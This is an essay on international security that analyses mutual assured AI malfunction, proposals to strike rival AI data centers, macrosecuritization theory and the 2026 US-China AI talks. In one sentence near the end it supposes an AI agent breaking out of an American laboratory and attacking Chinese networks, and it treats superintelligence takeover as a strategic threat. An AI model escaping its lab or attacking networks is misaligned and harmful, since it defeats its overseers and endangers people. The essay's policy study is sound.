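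Iraq is a discouraging precedent for such strikes. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor had pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and more determined weapons program. The United States is far richer than Iraq was and would find it much easier to rebuild.

To consider whether governments should want MAIM, Delaney compares three outcomes, in which sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China stands aside while the United States races ahead. People who think researchers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of missile strikes to get one, but those who expect nuclear winter to follow will not. The practical advice for supporters of MAIM is to build data centers in remote places, stop short of the strictest cybersecurity and draw up war plans for halting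 a rival's project. For supporters of a race, it is to fortify the data centers and commit the country to severe retaliation.

### Visibility, red lines and escalation

A government can sabotage a rival's breakthrough only if it can tell that the breakthrough is near. Jason Ross Arnold, one of MAIM's critics, warned that rivals see little of each other's projects and that a sudden jump in ability could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues worried that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, which would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think MAIM lessens the danger by giving governments a reason to let each other observe their projects.

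This reply holds only if states would turn to sabotage anyway. If they would otherwise watch their rivals, worry and build their own systems, a doctrine that encourages them to act on ambiguous evidence adds a new risk.

David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, objects that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, which may leave no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that inspectors could in any case help enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety. Their answer is reasonable once inspectors are in place, but until then governments would have to rely on spies, who may learn of a recursion some time after it starts.

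Several critics have also objected that MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it has one, the recursion, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals, for example, have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the exact limit. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more cautious in Europe than it would otherwise be, even though it does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down a jet.

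These examples are less helpful than they look because everybody notices when a power grid goes down or a jet crosses a border, and the only doubt is about the response. AI companies, by contrast, can automate their research gradually. Delaney calls this salami slicing and points out that China might never face a single moment that justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the point, agreeing that a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching something as vague as "AGI" would not shape the rival's behavior.

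Rehman and colleagues made a sharper objection about incentives: a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a government values winning the race at *V*, compared with holding back, and expects sabotage to stop it with probability *s* and do it further harm *C* beyond the loss of the project. Leaving aside the downsides of the race itself, the government does better to race whenever (1 − *s*) × *V* is greater than *s* × *C*. If *C* is zero, racing is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, holding back is better only if *C* is more than a ninth of *V*, which is a great deal of harm if winning means world dominance.

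Hendrycks and Khoja's reply amounts to a list of ways to change these quantities. Rivals can threaten to escalate, which raises *C*. The racing country must pay to harden its sites, which leaves less for research. If it continues anyway, it reveals its intentions. They add that MAIM is useful even when it only slows a determined racer or steers it toward less dangerous methods. The argument is coherent, but most of the deterrence comes from the threat of harm beyond the AI project, which is also the threat most likely to start a war.

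A government can wait under MAD because it can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires it to act before the rival finishes its AI project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore describes MAIM as a "hyperactive" version of MAD with a "relentless danger of preemptive action". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is preemptive and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They say that critics should not judge it by the standards of a retaliatory strategy, and they hope it will hold for some years until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

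By 2026, RAND researchers were looking for ways to reduce the pressure to strike first. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack does not need to fire early. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the term to the arrival of AGI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A government that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have much less reason to sabotage the rival's project.

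### MAIM as a securitizing move

MAIM has every part of a securitizing move. The referent object is the state, the existential threat is a rival's sole possession of superintelligence, and the point of no return is the intelligence recursion. Sabotage is both the way out and the extraordinary measure. Unusually, the argument fits every great power equally well, so each state can be both the referent object and the threat. American officials can find in it a reason to fear a Chinese project, and Chinese officials can use it against an American one.

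Hendrycks and Khoja also try to recast the data center as a weapon rather than civilian infrastructure. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the bid for dominance, that building superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotage would then be self-defense. An audience that accepts this argument will see the government that attacks first as the defender and the AI company as part of an assault, even though the company's aims may have been purely commercial.

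Amir Lupovici, an Israeli scholar of international relations, connected securitization theory with the study of deterrence in *Toward a Securitization Theory of Deterrence* (2019). Deterrence theorists usually study the government making a threat and the government weighing it. Securitization theory adds the threatening government's own officials, legislators and voters, who have to accept that the matter is serious enough to justify carrying out the threat. A threat to bomb a foreign data center is not very credible if the public at home thinks data centers only store things like photographs.

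The rival is also part of the audience. It must at least believe that the threat is sincere, which is all that Yudkowsky asked of a government outside his ban. But the speech that makes the deterrent credible may also persuade the rival that superintelligence is worth building first. If Chinese officials agree that sole possession of superintelligence would end other countries' independence, they have as much reason to hurry their own project as to stop the American one.

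In an earlier book, *The Power of Deterrence* (2016), Lupovici argued that states such as the United States and Israel can come to see themselves as successful deterrers and may go to war to restore that image after a threat fails. A government that had publicly promised to sabotage any recursion could likewise feel bound to attack to protect its reputation, even if its analysts had begun to doubt the danger.

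In its abstract, *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". This is partly accurate, since AI projects are vulnerable and states with capable hackers could damage them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake.

Vulnerability amounts to deterrence only if a government holds back, or at least hesitates, because it expects sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name no government that has done so, and no state that has sabotaged a rival's bid for superintelligence. They grant that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and say that norms "should shift" toward accepting sabotage. If the norms still have to shift, MAIM was at most a forecast in 2025. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of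 the paper posted to an online forum, is more careful, saying that states "may" sabotage competing projects and that the world is "already approaching" MAIM.

Repeating the stronger wording could still help make it true. A government can start preparing sabotage because it hears that its rivals have done so, just as a solvent bank can fail because depositors hear that it is failing. Something similar happened with nuclear strategy. In 1992 the political scientist Emanuel Adler showed how American experts developed ideas about arms control and passed them on to Soviet scientists and officials, whose acceptance made the agreements of the 1970s possible. Delaney says supporters of MAIM should raise China's awareness of the risks, which would be unnecessary if China already saw the world as MAIM describes it.

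"Superintelligence Strategy" says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes" the strategic situation of AI superpowers. This claim is best read as both a report about how easy AI projects are to attack and a securitizing move about what states will do. That reading might well fit the paper's aims, since the paper urges governments to adopt MAIM and presents it as safer than a race without rules. But the description could spread faster than the safeguards, because a government can decide on its own that a rival's research is a mortal threat, while inspections and agreed red lines require the rival's cooperation.

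### The CNAS report and its headlines

On August 27, 2026, seventeen months after *Superintelligence Strategy*, CNAS published Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which brought the idea of stopping a Chinese project into ordinary Washington policy advice. Stokes is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific security program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. His report supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what would follow for competition between the United States and China. It does not predict when AGI will arrive.

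Its executive summary makes nine recommendations. One is to run an exercise on the circumstances in which the United States "might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project and the means it would use. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, track the inputs that AGI requires, prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and cushion AGI's effects on society.

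The full report goes further than the summary. The United States leads by some months, but Stokes thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China ahead. In that case, he writes, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before the system is finished. Officials would have to decide which sites to attack and with which weapons, and estimate the risk of a general war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, quotes him as calling it the most dangerous option and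 the one most likely to lead to war.

At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

News outlets reduced this to a slogan within about two weeks. CNAS (2026) had introduced the report in a newsletter of September 2 as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries. Wilkins's headline of September 4, in the online magazine Futurism, fairly said that it was time to "consider" strikes. On the same day, an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), called this a proposal to strike. An AI wrote the entry, and the OECD does not treat it as an official view. By September 11, the German site WinFuture was telling readers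 in *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), or "Insane Proposal", that according to an expert the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers. On the technology site TechRadar, Collins (2026) attributed the command in the title *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* to the official.

The headlines misstate Stokes's position. They omit that he wrote of considering action if China is about to reach AGI first, and they omit his warning about war. Read alone, the executive summary is misleading in the other direction, because it uses the mild word "intervene" for a set of options that includes preventive bombing.

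The difference matters for securitization because Stokes asks officials to find out what they would want to authorize, not to authorize a strike. Much of his report also plays down the stakes. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost, and might fail. That undercuts the first of Delaney's three claims. It also leaves the case for bombing rather weak, because a government has little reason to risk nuclear war over a technology that might not bring dominance.

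The exercise could still let a later president make the case for an attack quickly, because agencies would already have picked targets and decided what evidence would justify one. The planners would also have trouble setting a red line. Stokes's trigger is AGI, a threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss as too vague, and Stokes himself warns that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable.

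An exercise might equally lead officials to reject the idea by making them work through China's response to a strike. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes similar games that RAND has been running, called the Day After AGI exercises. Players face an acute crisis for American security that is also a step toward a future transformed by AI, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Such a game could become a small-scale securitization if the players came to believe in a point of no return and decided that the usual procedures were too slow.

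Guancha (观察者网) covered the report for Chinese readers on September 4 in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which translates as "'Reckless in the extreme': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers". The opening phrase closely matches a remark by William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who had called such strikes "the height of recklessness". According to Guancha's summary, the report uses a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. In that version, China's data centers are the referent object and the United States is the threat. A Chinese official could readily cite the article when seeking money to fortify those data centers or to prepare sabotage of American ones.

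### Data centers under fire in the Gulf

By the time Stokes wrote, a state had already attacked data centers. After the United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. According to *Data Center Warfare*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, these strikes hit three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banks and payment platforms. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, to be legitimate military targets.

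These attacks show that a state at war will treat data centers as targets, and that their owners cannot count on stopping every drone. But they are poor evidence for MAIM. Iran did not need to convince anyone that an AI in Bahrain might one day rule the world. The war had already begun, and the buildings were already valuable to its enemies and their partners. Iran's leaders could also see the results at once, when customers' payments failed.

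A peacetime strike on a Chinese AGI project would be different because the attack would itself start the fighting. The attacker would have to justify it by what a model might become, and could never prove that the strike had prevented anything. The Chinese government could say that the site had been designing medicines, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise. Hartung objected to this kind of strike. He condemned attacks on data centers "based on how they might or might not be used in the future", and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

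The attacks in the Gulf may nevertheless make the second kind of strike easier to propose. One of the facilitating conditions in the 1998 book is that people already associate the object with danger, and data centers had no such reputation before 2026. The Modern War Institute now classes them as strategic targets and points to very large campuses planned in the United States, including one in Texas that would draw eleven gigawatts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of such sites as a strategic choice as well as a commercial one. Officials used to defending data centers against missiles will find it less strange to propose striking a rival's.

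Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. A government that feared its rival's AI could then justify bombing a data center as an attack on the enemy's war economy, without having to persuade anyone that superintelligence was possible.

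## Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

Yudkowsky wants governments to protect everyone from an AI, while supporters of MAIM and planners such as Stokes want them to protect a state from a rival that has one. Both appeals could lead to a missile strike on the same data center. Until then, however, someone who fears the AI itself wants the rivals to stop together, while someone who fears only the rival has a reason to keep building until the other side stops.

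### Why it is easier to speak for a state

*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the idea of macrosecuritization to cover a level of politics that the Copenhagen School had mostly neglected. In a macrosecuritization, the referent object (the thing to be protected) is larger than any state. When one succeeds, people treat smaller conflicts as parts of a larger one. During the Cold War, for example, governments treated local quarrels in Asia as part of the struggle between communism and capitalism. Buzan and Wæver proposed three other candidates: the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the American "war on terror".

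A referent object larger than a state can be something other than humanity. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* lists four kinds of universal claim that Buzan and Wæver distinguished. Some speakers defend beliefs they think would benefit all people, as Marxists and Christians have. Some claim superior rights for one group, as the Nazis did. Others defend an institution that exists everywhere, such as state sovereignty, or warn of a physical danger to everyone, such as nuclear war. A warning that AI will kill us all is about physical danger, whereas a call to save the free world from Chinese AI defends a set of beliefs, even if the speaker adds that the whole world will benefit.

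The Copenhagen School expected most securitization to happen between states, for two reasons. States can easily cast one another as threats, since a neighbor has an army and usually a history of quarrels. A speaker who wants to protect the whole world also has trouble finding an audience, because there is no world parliament to grant emergency powers as a national parliament can.

Vuori adds a legal reason. Most states have laws that give officials extra powers in a national emergency. When an international body declares a climate emergency, it recognizes the danger and stresses its seriousness, but the declaration gives officials no extra powers. A government can also deal with many national threats alone or with allies, whereas a speaker who warns of a global threat may be asking governments to vote to give up some of their sovereignty.

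Global claims can still spread widely. After September 2001 the United States persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies to adopt its language about terrorism. But Vuori notes that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq showed the limits of American dominance, and that the language worked better in some places than in others. In Indonesia, anticommunism had fitted an older local vocabulary about "bad elements" in society, but the war on terror never caught on as well.

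### Sears's theory of failure

In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the Canadian international relations scholar Nathan Sears sought to explain why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy them all.

Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on a subject presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger. This test is stricter than the Copenhagen School's, which depends on whether an audience accepts that survival is at stake. Sears would count it as a failure if governments agreed that a technology threatens everyone, signed a declaration of alarm and carried on as before.

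He attributes such failures to competition between two narratives. In humanity securitization, the referent object is humankind and the threat is the danger itself, so the remedy is universal restraint. National securitization instead takes the state as the referent object and usually a rival as the threat, so the remedy is strength. Each narrative is presented as taking priority over all other concerns, but a government cannot prioritize both at once.

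No world body can speak and act for humanity, so the great powers settle the contest among themselves. If they reach a consensus that a danger threatens all of humanity and outranks their other concerns, macrosecuritization can succeed. Sears names three variables that influence whether they do:

1. How stable the distribution of power among states is.
2. How much influence the people who make security claims at home, such as scientists and generals, have over their government, and what those people want.
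3. What political leaders believe about the threats they face.

When these conditions favor the national story, leaders fear their rivals more than the danger they share with them.

### The bomb, germ weapons and AI

Sears's first case is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it became a source of suspicion. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

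This securitizing move was about as well formed as one can be, but all three of Sears's variables were unfavorable. The world war had upset the old balance of power. American scientists who wanted international control had lost ground to officials who wanted to keep the bomb, a shift that began when the army took over the project. President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for such a drastic remedy, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The United States would not give up its weapons until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first. By the end of the year the plan had no real prospect of adoption.

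The second case, the Biological Weapons Convention, went better. Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968, President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and states began signing the convention in 1972. By then the superpowers had a fairly stable nuclear balance. American commanders were not much attached to germ weapons, and Nixon thought he could deter an attack without them.

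By Sears's own definition, however, this success is doubtful, because the great powers agreed on a rule but did not do enough to remove the danger. The convention has no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history.

The AI case begins in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. Governments soon heard AI described instead as a contest between nations. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2021 the American commission that Schmidt chaired urged Washington to stay ahead of China. Sears concluded that governments had securitized AI mainly as a technology of national supremacy. His variables would predict this, since China's rise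 was unsettling the balance of power and leaders saw AI as a way to gain from the change.

Three cases, one of them unfinished, cannot establish a general theory. Sears also looked more briefly at other attempts, including partial successes on the ozone hole and the spread of nuclear weapons. In those two cases, as with germ weapons, the great powers gave up little. Chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear arms. Great powers may therefore speak for humanity when restraint means giving up little, and for the nation when it means giving up a lot. If so, the story they tell would partly reflect their interests, and advanced AI would be a very hard case because it could bring both wealth and military power.

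*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) proposes a different explanation. It holds that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, and that existing studies do not explain this convincingly. It looks for the cause in how such warnings deal with time, because calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's time could run out. That could matter for AI as well, since Yudkowsky asks people to imagine the end of history at a date he cannot name.

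### Aschenbrenner's essay and the race it describes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, that AGI was plausible by 2027. He also argued that the American government would end up running a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, in order to develop superintelligence before China did. Gideon Futerman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, replied the same year that Aschenbrenner was telling exactly the kind of story that Sears had found most dangerous.

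Futerman's evidence includes word counts. Aschenbrenner uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humankind, while three describe an "existential race" with China. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He says he worries most that China or another adversary will steal a nearly finished system just before AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

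The counts are weak evidence by themselves, because anyone writing about what a government should do will mention national security often. The uses of "existential" are better evidence, since they show whom Aschenbrenner regards as the threat. He does say that "we must not screw it up", and he wants an American lead partly so that researchers have time to make the technology safe. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner may believe an American victory would be good for everyone, but thinks that an appeal to the free world works in practice much like an appeal to the nation, as it did in the Cold War.

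The more serious charge is that the essay helps to create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner presents the race as a fact that sensible people must adjust to. Futerman replies that governments have to be persuaded to treat AI as a matter of national survival, and that the essay tries to persuade them. If they are persuaded, they will spend heavily on AI, make decisions in secret and dismiss a pause as surrender. Aschenbrenner's forecast would then come true partly because people believed it. Other works make similar appeals. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, recommends viewing AI "through a national security lens".

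It is hard to establish whether the essay had this effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a November 2024 proposal by a commission appointed by Congress for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The proposal came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, but the commission deals with competition with China every year and might have reached the same view without him.

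Futerman argues more convincingly that experts can influence governments. Communities of scientists helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole and, less successfully, on the climate. Aschenbrenner compares his circle to the physicists Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. Futerman finds this comparison unfortunate, because Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried and failed to restrain the weapon they had helped create, while Teller spent decades arguing for larger arsenals.

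### Would governments race anyway?

A skeptic can answer that states have reasons to race regardless of what anyone writes. A system that could do years of research in a month would be valuable to a government even if nobody had described AI as a security issue. On this view, Aschenbrenner has made a forecast, and critics should show that it is false rather than complain about its effects.

Futerman replies that the reasons to race are weaker than they look, even on Aschenbrenner's assumptions. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence and that China will understand this. But a nuclear power that expects to become defenseless has a strong motive to attack first. Neither side could therefore count on building superintelligence without being attacked, and both would gain from an agreement not to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which Futerman wrote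 with Corin Katzke, extends this into a general argument that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. MAIM rests on much the same logic.

Governments also sometimes race without a real competitor. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany had no prospect of a bomb, and in the late 1950s American politicians campaigned on a nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. These cases support Futerman's view that beliefs about a race can drive behavior on their own.

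His argument shows that a race would be unwise, but not that governments would avoid it. They would avoid it only if leaders saw the danger of a first strike as clearly as the prize, and each trusted that the other saw it too. Sears's theory also gives the skeptic some support, because the first of its three variables is the distribution of power, which an essay cannot change. If a shift in power produces both the rivalry and the talk of national survival, changing the talk may accomplish less than Futerman hopes.

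Aschenbrenner objects that a treaty would be unstable. When the technology moves quickly, a country that secretly broke the agreement might gain a decisive lead before the others could respond. Futerman answers that an agreement on superintelligence would in one respect be easier to reach than the Baruch Plan. In 1946 one side already had the bomb, whereas nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up, and neither side can be sure of winning a race. He thinks that if each side could watch the other closely enough, the implicit threat of force would help deter both from cheating.

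That reply is strongest while secret projects have to be large. Futerman suggested in 2024 that AGI might prove so expensive that only a government that made it its top priority would pay for it. A pause would then mean declining to spend a vast sum. Since then, private companies have financed enormous data centers without a national project, so a pause would now require governments to stop work that is well under way.

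Another objection is that there is no time for diplomacy. Futerman points out that the Baruch Plan took only about a year to draft and negotiate, and that a temporary pause could allow more time. The precedent shows that frightened governments can negotiate quickly, but because those negotiations failed, it is not evidence that they can reach agreement quickly.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can also argue that the United States should race first and slow down once it has a comfortable lead. Futerman considers this unrealistic. A government would have to convince its officials and voters that supremacy is a condition of survival, then persuade them to stop treating it that way once the country had achieved it. In the theory's terms, the plan requires a successful national securitization followed by desecuritization on a schedule. A lead of a few months would leave very little time for desecuritization.

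Sears and Futerman generally treat the nation and humanity as competitors for a government's attention. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that measures to protect humanity will succeed only if states present them as serving their own security. He is writing about nuclear war, which would destroy the states that fought it along with everyone else. The same reasoning applies to an AI that nobody can control, because it would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. Whether a government supports a shared halt may therefore depend more on what it fears than on whom it wants to protect. Even a general who cares only about his own country could support one if he sees the AI as a threat, and not just the rival country.

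### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why the world still has nuclear weapons eighty years after many people called for their abolition. It gives two reasons, and both could apply to other dangerous technologies.

People disagreed about the danger of the atomic bomb when it would have been easiest to control. Leading scientists and many politicians thought it was dangerous enough to require international control or even a world government, but the leaders who had to agree were unconvinced. By the time most people accepted the danger, alliances, military careers and war plans depended on the weapon. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people can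 change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing course is difficult and expensive.

The second reason is that many people think nuclear weapons prevent major wars. If they are right, the weapons replace a frequent disaster with a rare but much worse one. Each generation gets most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born.

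This arrangement lasts because no single president ever has an urgent reason to end it, although keeping it indefinitely makes disaster almost certain. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. A president who serves for four years runs a risk of about 4 percent and will probably leave office thinking that deterrence works. Over a century, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

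Public opinion does not create the urgency either. Surveys during and since the Cold War have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. American researchers suggested in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about, whereas unemployment and inflation were current problems. These people accept that the threat is existential but don't demand extraordinary measures. For a securitizing actor, this may be worse than disbelief, because more evidence of the threat will not change it.

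The argument about early disagreement applies quite well to AI. Researchers and politicians differ widely over whether advanced AI could end humanity, while banks, hospitals and armies are coming to depend on it. If they are still arguing in ten years, a halt will be far more disruptive than it would be today. Futerman points out that nobody has a superintelligence to give up, but this advantage shrinks as companies and governments come to rely on its predecessors.

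The argument about rare disasters is harder to apply to AI. People keep nuclear weapons in the hope of never using them, while they keep AI because it is useful every day. Many writers also expect the danger from superintelligence to peak with the first such system. They think that if engineers make that system safe, the worst is over, and that if they fail, there is no second attempt. The danger from nuclear deterrence, by contrast, lasts as long as the weapons do. The case for treating AI like nuclear weapons is that the work of making it safe may never end. That work could be more like fighting all disease than like eliminating polio, and a system that is safe this year might not stay safe.

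Even if the danger does come all at once, the years before it could follow the nuclear pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before, except the top rung, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Suppose a climber cares only about his expected earnings and treats the explosion as merely losing all his money. If *r* is the chance that the next rung is the top one, another step multiplies his expected earnings by 5 × (1 − *r*), which is a gain as long as *r* is below 80 percent. Because this calculation leaves out everyone's lives, he can do it correctly at every rung and still kill everybody.

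### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In Sears's theory, success depends on consensus among the great powers. Three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026 offer a test of this. They discussed AI each time, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

In May they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who said at a press briefing that the two countries should work together so that AI would contribute to human civilization and common welfare. He did not mention a threat. In July, when plans to hold the talks in September were reported, Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race.

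The most definite commitments came in September. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House statement issued after the summit included a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents and an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence". The two countries also set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. The incident channel is the most firmly established of these commitments because CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes it to both governments. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

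The new name makes the agreement sound larger than it is. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for systems that far surpass humans, so a dialogue on super intelligence can be about export rules or chatbots. The name could also make future limits on superintelligence harder to negotiate, because officials who wanted a ban would have to explain that they did not mean the AI people already use.

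The November agreement is less certain because it rests on an official's account. In a television interview the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no document. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

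Bessent described the agreement in two ways, saying once that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and another time that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Unless the two governments have put the agreement in writing, neither can easily hold the other to either version.

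None of this amounts to the consensus Sears had in mind, which would require the leaders to agree that AI threatens all of humanity and that this danger takes priority over their rivalry. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control.

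Xi's position is closer to humanity securitization, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from fear of AI. He has long spoken of a "community of a shared future for humankind", and Vuori shows how such language also supports China's standing among the major powers. Claims about global security tend to sound as if they came from no one in particular and served no country's interest. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) similarly question Sears's own appeal to humanity, which could serve as a cover for power.

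American policy that week followed the narrative of protecting the nation. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with this competition. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip rules to test the improvement in relations.

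Still, rivals can benefit from a hotline without agreeing about the risk of extinction. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, while each still regarded the other as its greatest threat. If an AI agent broke out of an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese networks, an incident channel would let the United States explain before China took the attack for an act of war. Sears's theory does little to account for such modest measures, because it concerns whether states have removed a danger, not whether they have made an accident less likely.

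The agreement on military AI would do less to prevent an attack on a data center, because it concerns only whether a human takes part in the decision. A president who ordered the bombing of a Chinese AI project after discussing it with his advisers would still be complying with the agreement.

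## Who can make the claim, and who must accept it

Consulting advisers might satisfy the agreement that Bessent described, but a president who planned to bomb a foreign AI project would also have to work out whose consent mattered, whether that of Congress, the voters, allied governments or the officers who would carry out the order. In securitization theory, success depends on an audience, but scholars have never settled who the audience is, and some would rather drop the audience from the theory.

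### Whether the words are enough

The 1998 book made securitization's success depend on an audience accepting the claim, but kept Wæver's earlier idea that the utterance itself securitizes an issue. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article about the case for invading Iraq, describes the resulting tension between securitization as a single event and as a two-stage process. Stritzel thinks the two ideas differ enough to lead the theory in separate directions.

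The best evidence that a claim of threat can take effect without an audience accepting it comes from law. In August 2023 President Biden signed an executive order declaring a national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI. The order let the Treasury restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on those technologies. Biden did not have to persuade the public, and most Americans probably never heard about the order. Donald Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border is a harder test, because both houses of Congress voted to end it. He vetoed their resolution, and the emergency stayed in force.

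Both declarations worked because Congress had given presidents these powers in the 1970s. In effect, Congress was an audience that had consented decades before anyone named the emergencies. It also limited those powers. An emergency declaration can block investment or move money between budgets, but it does not authorize an attack on another country.

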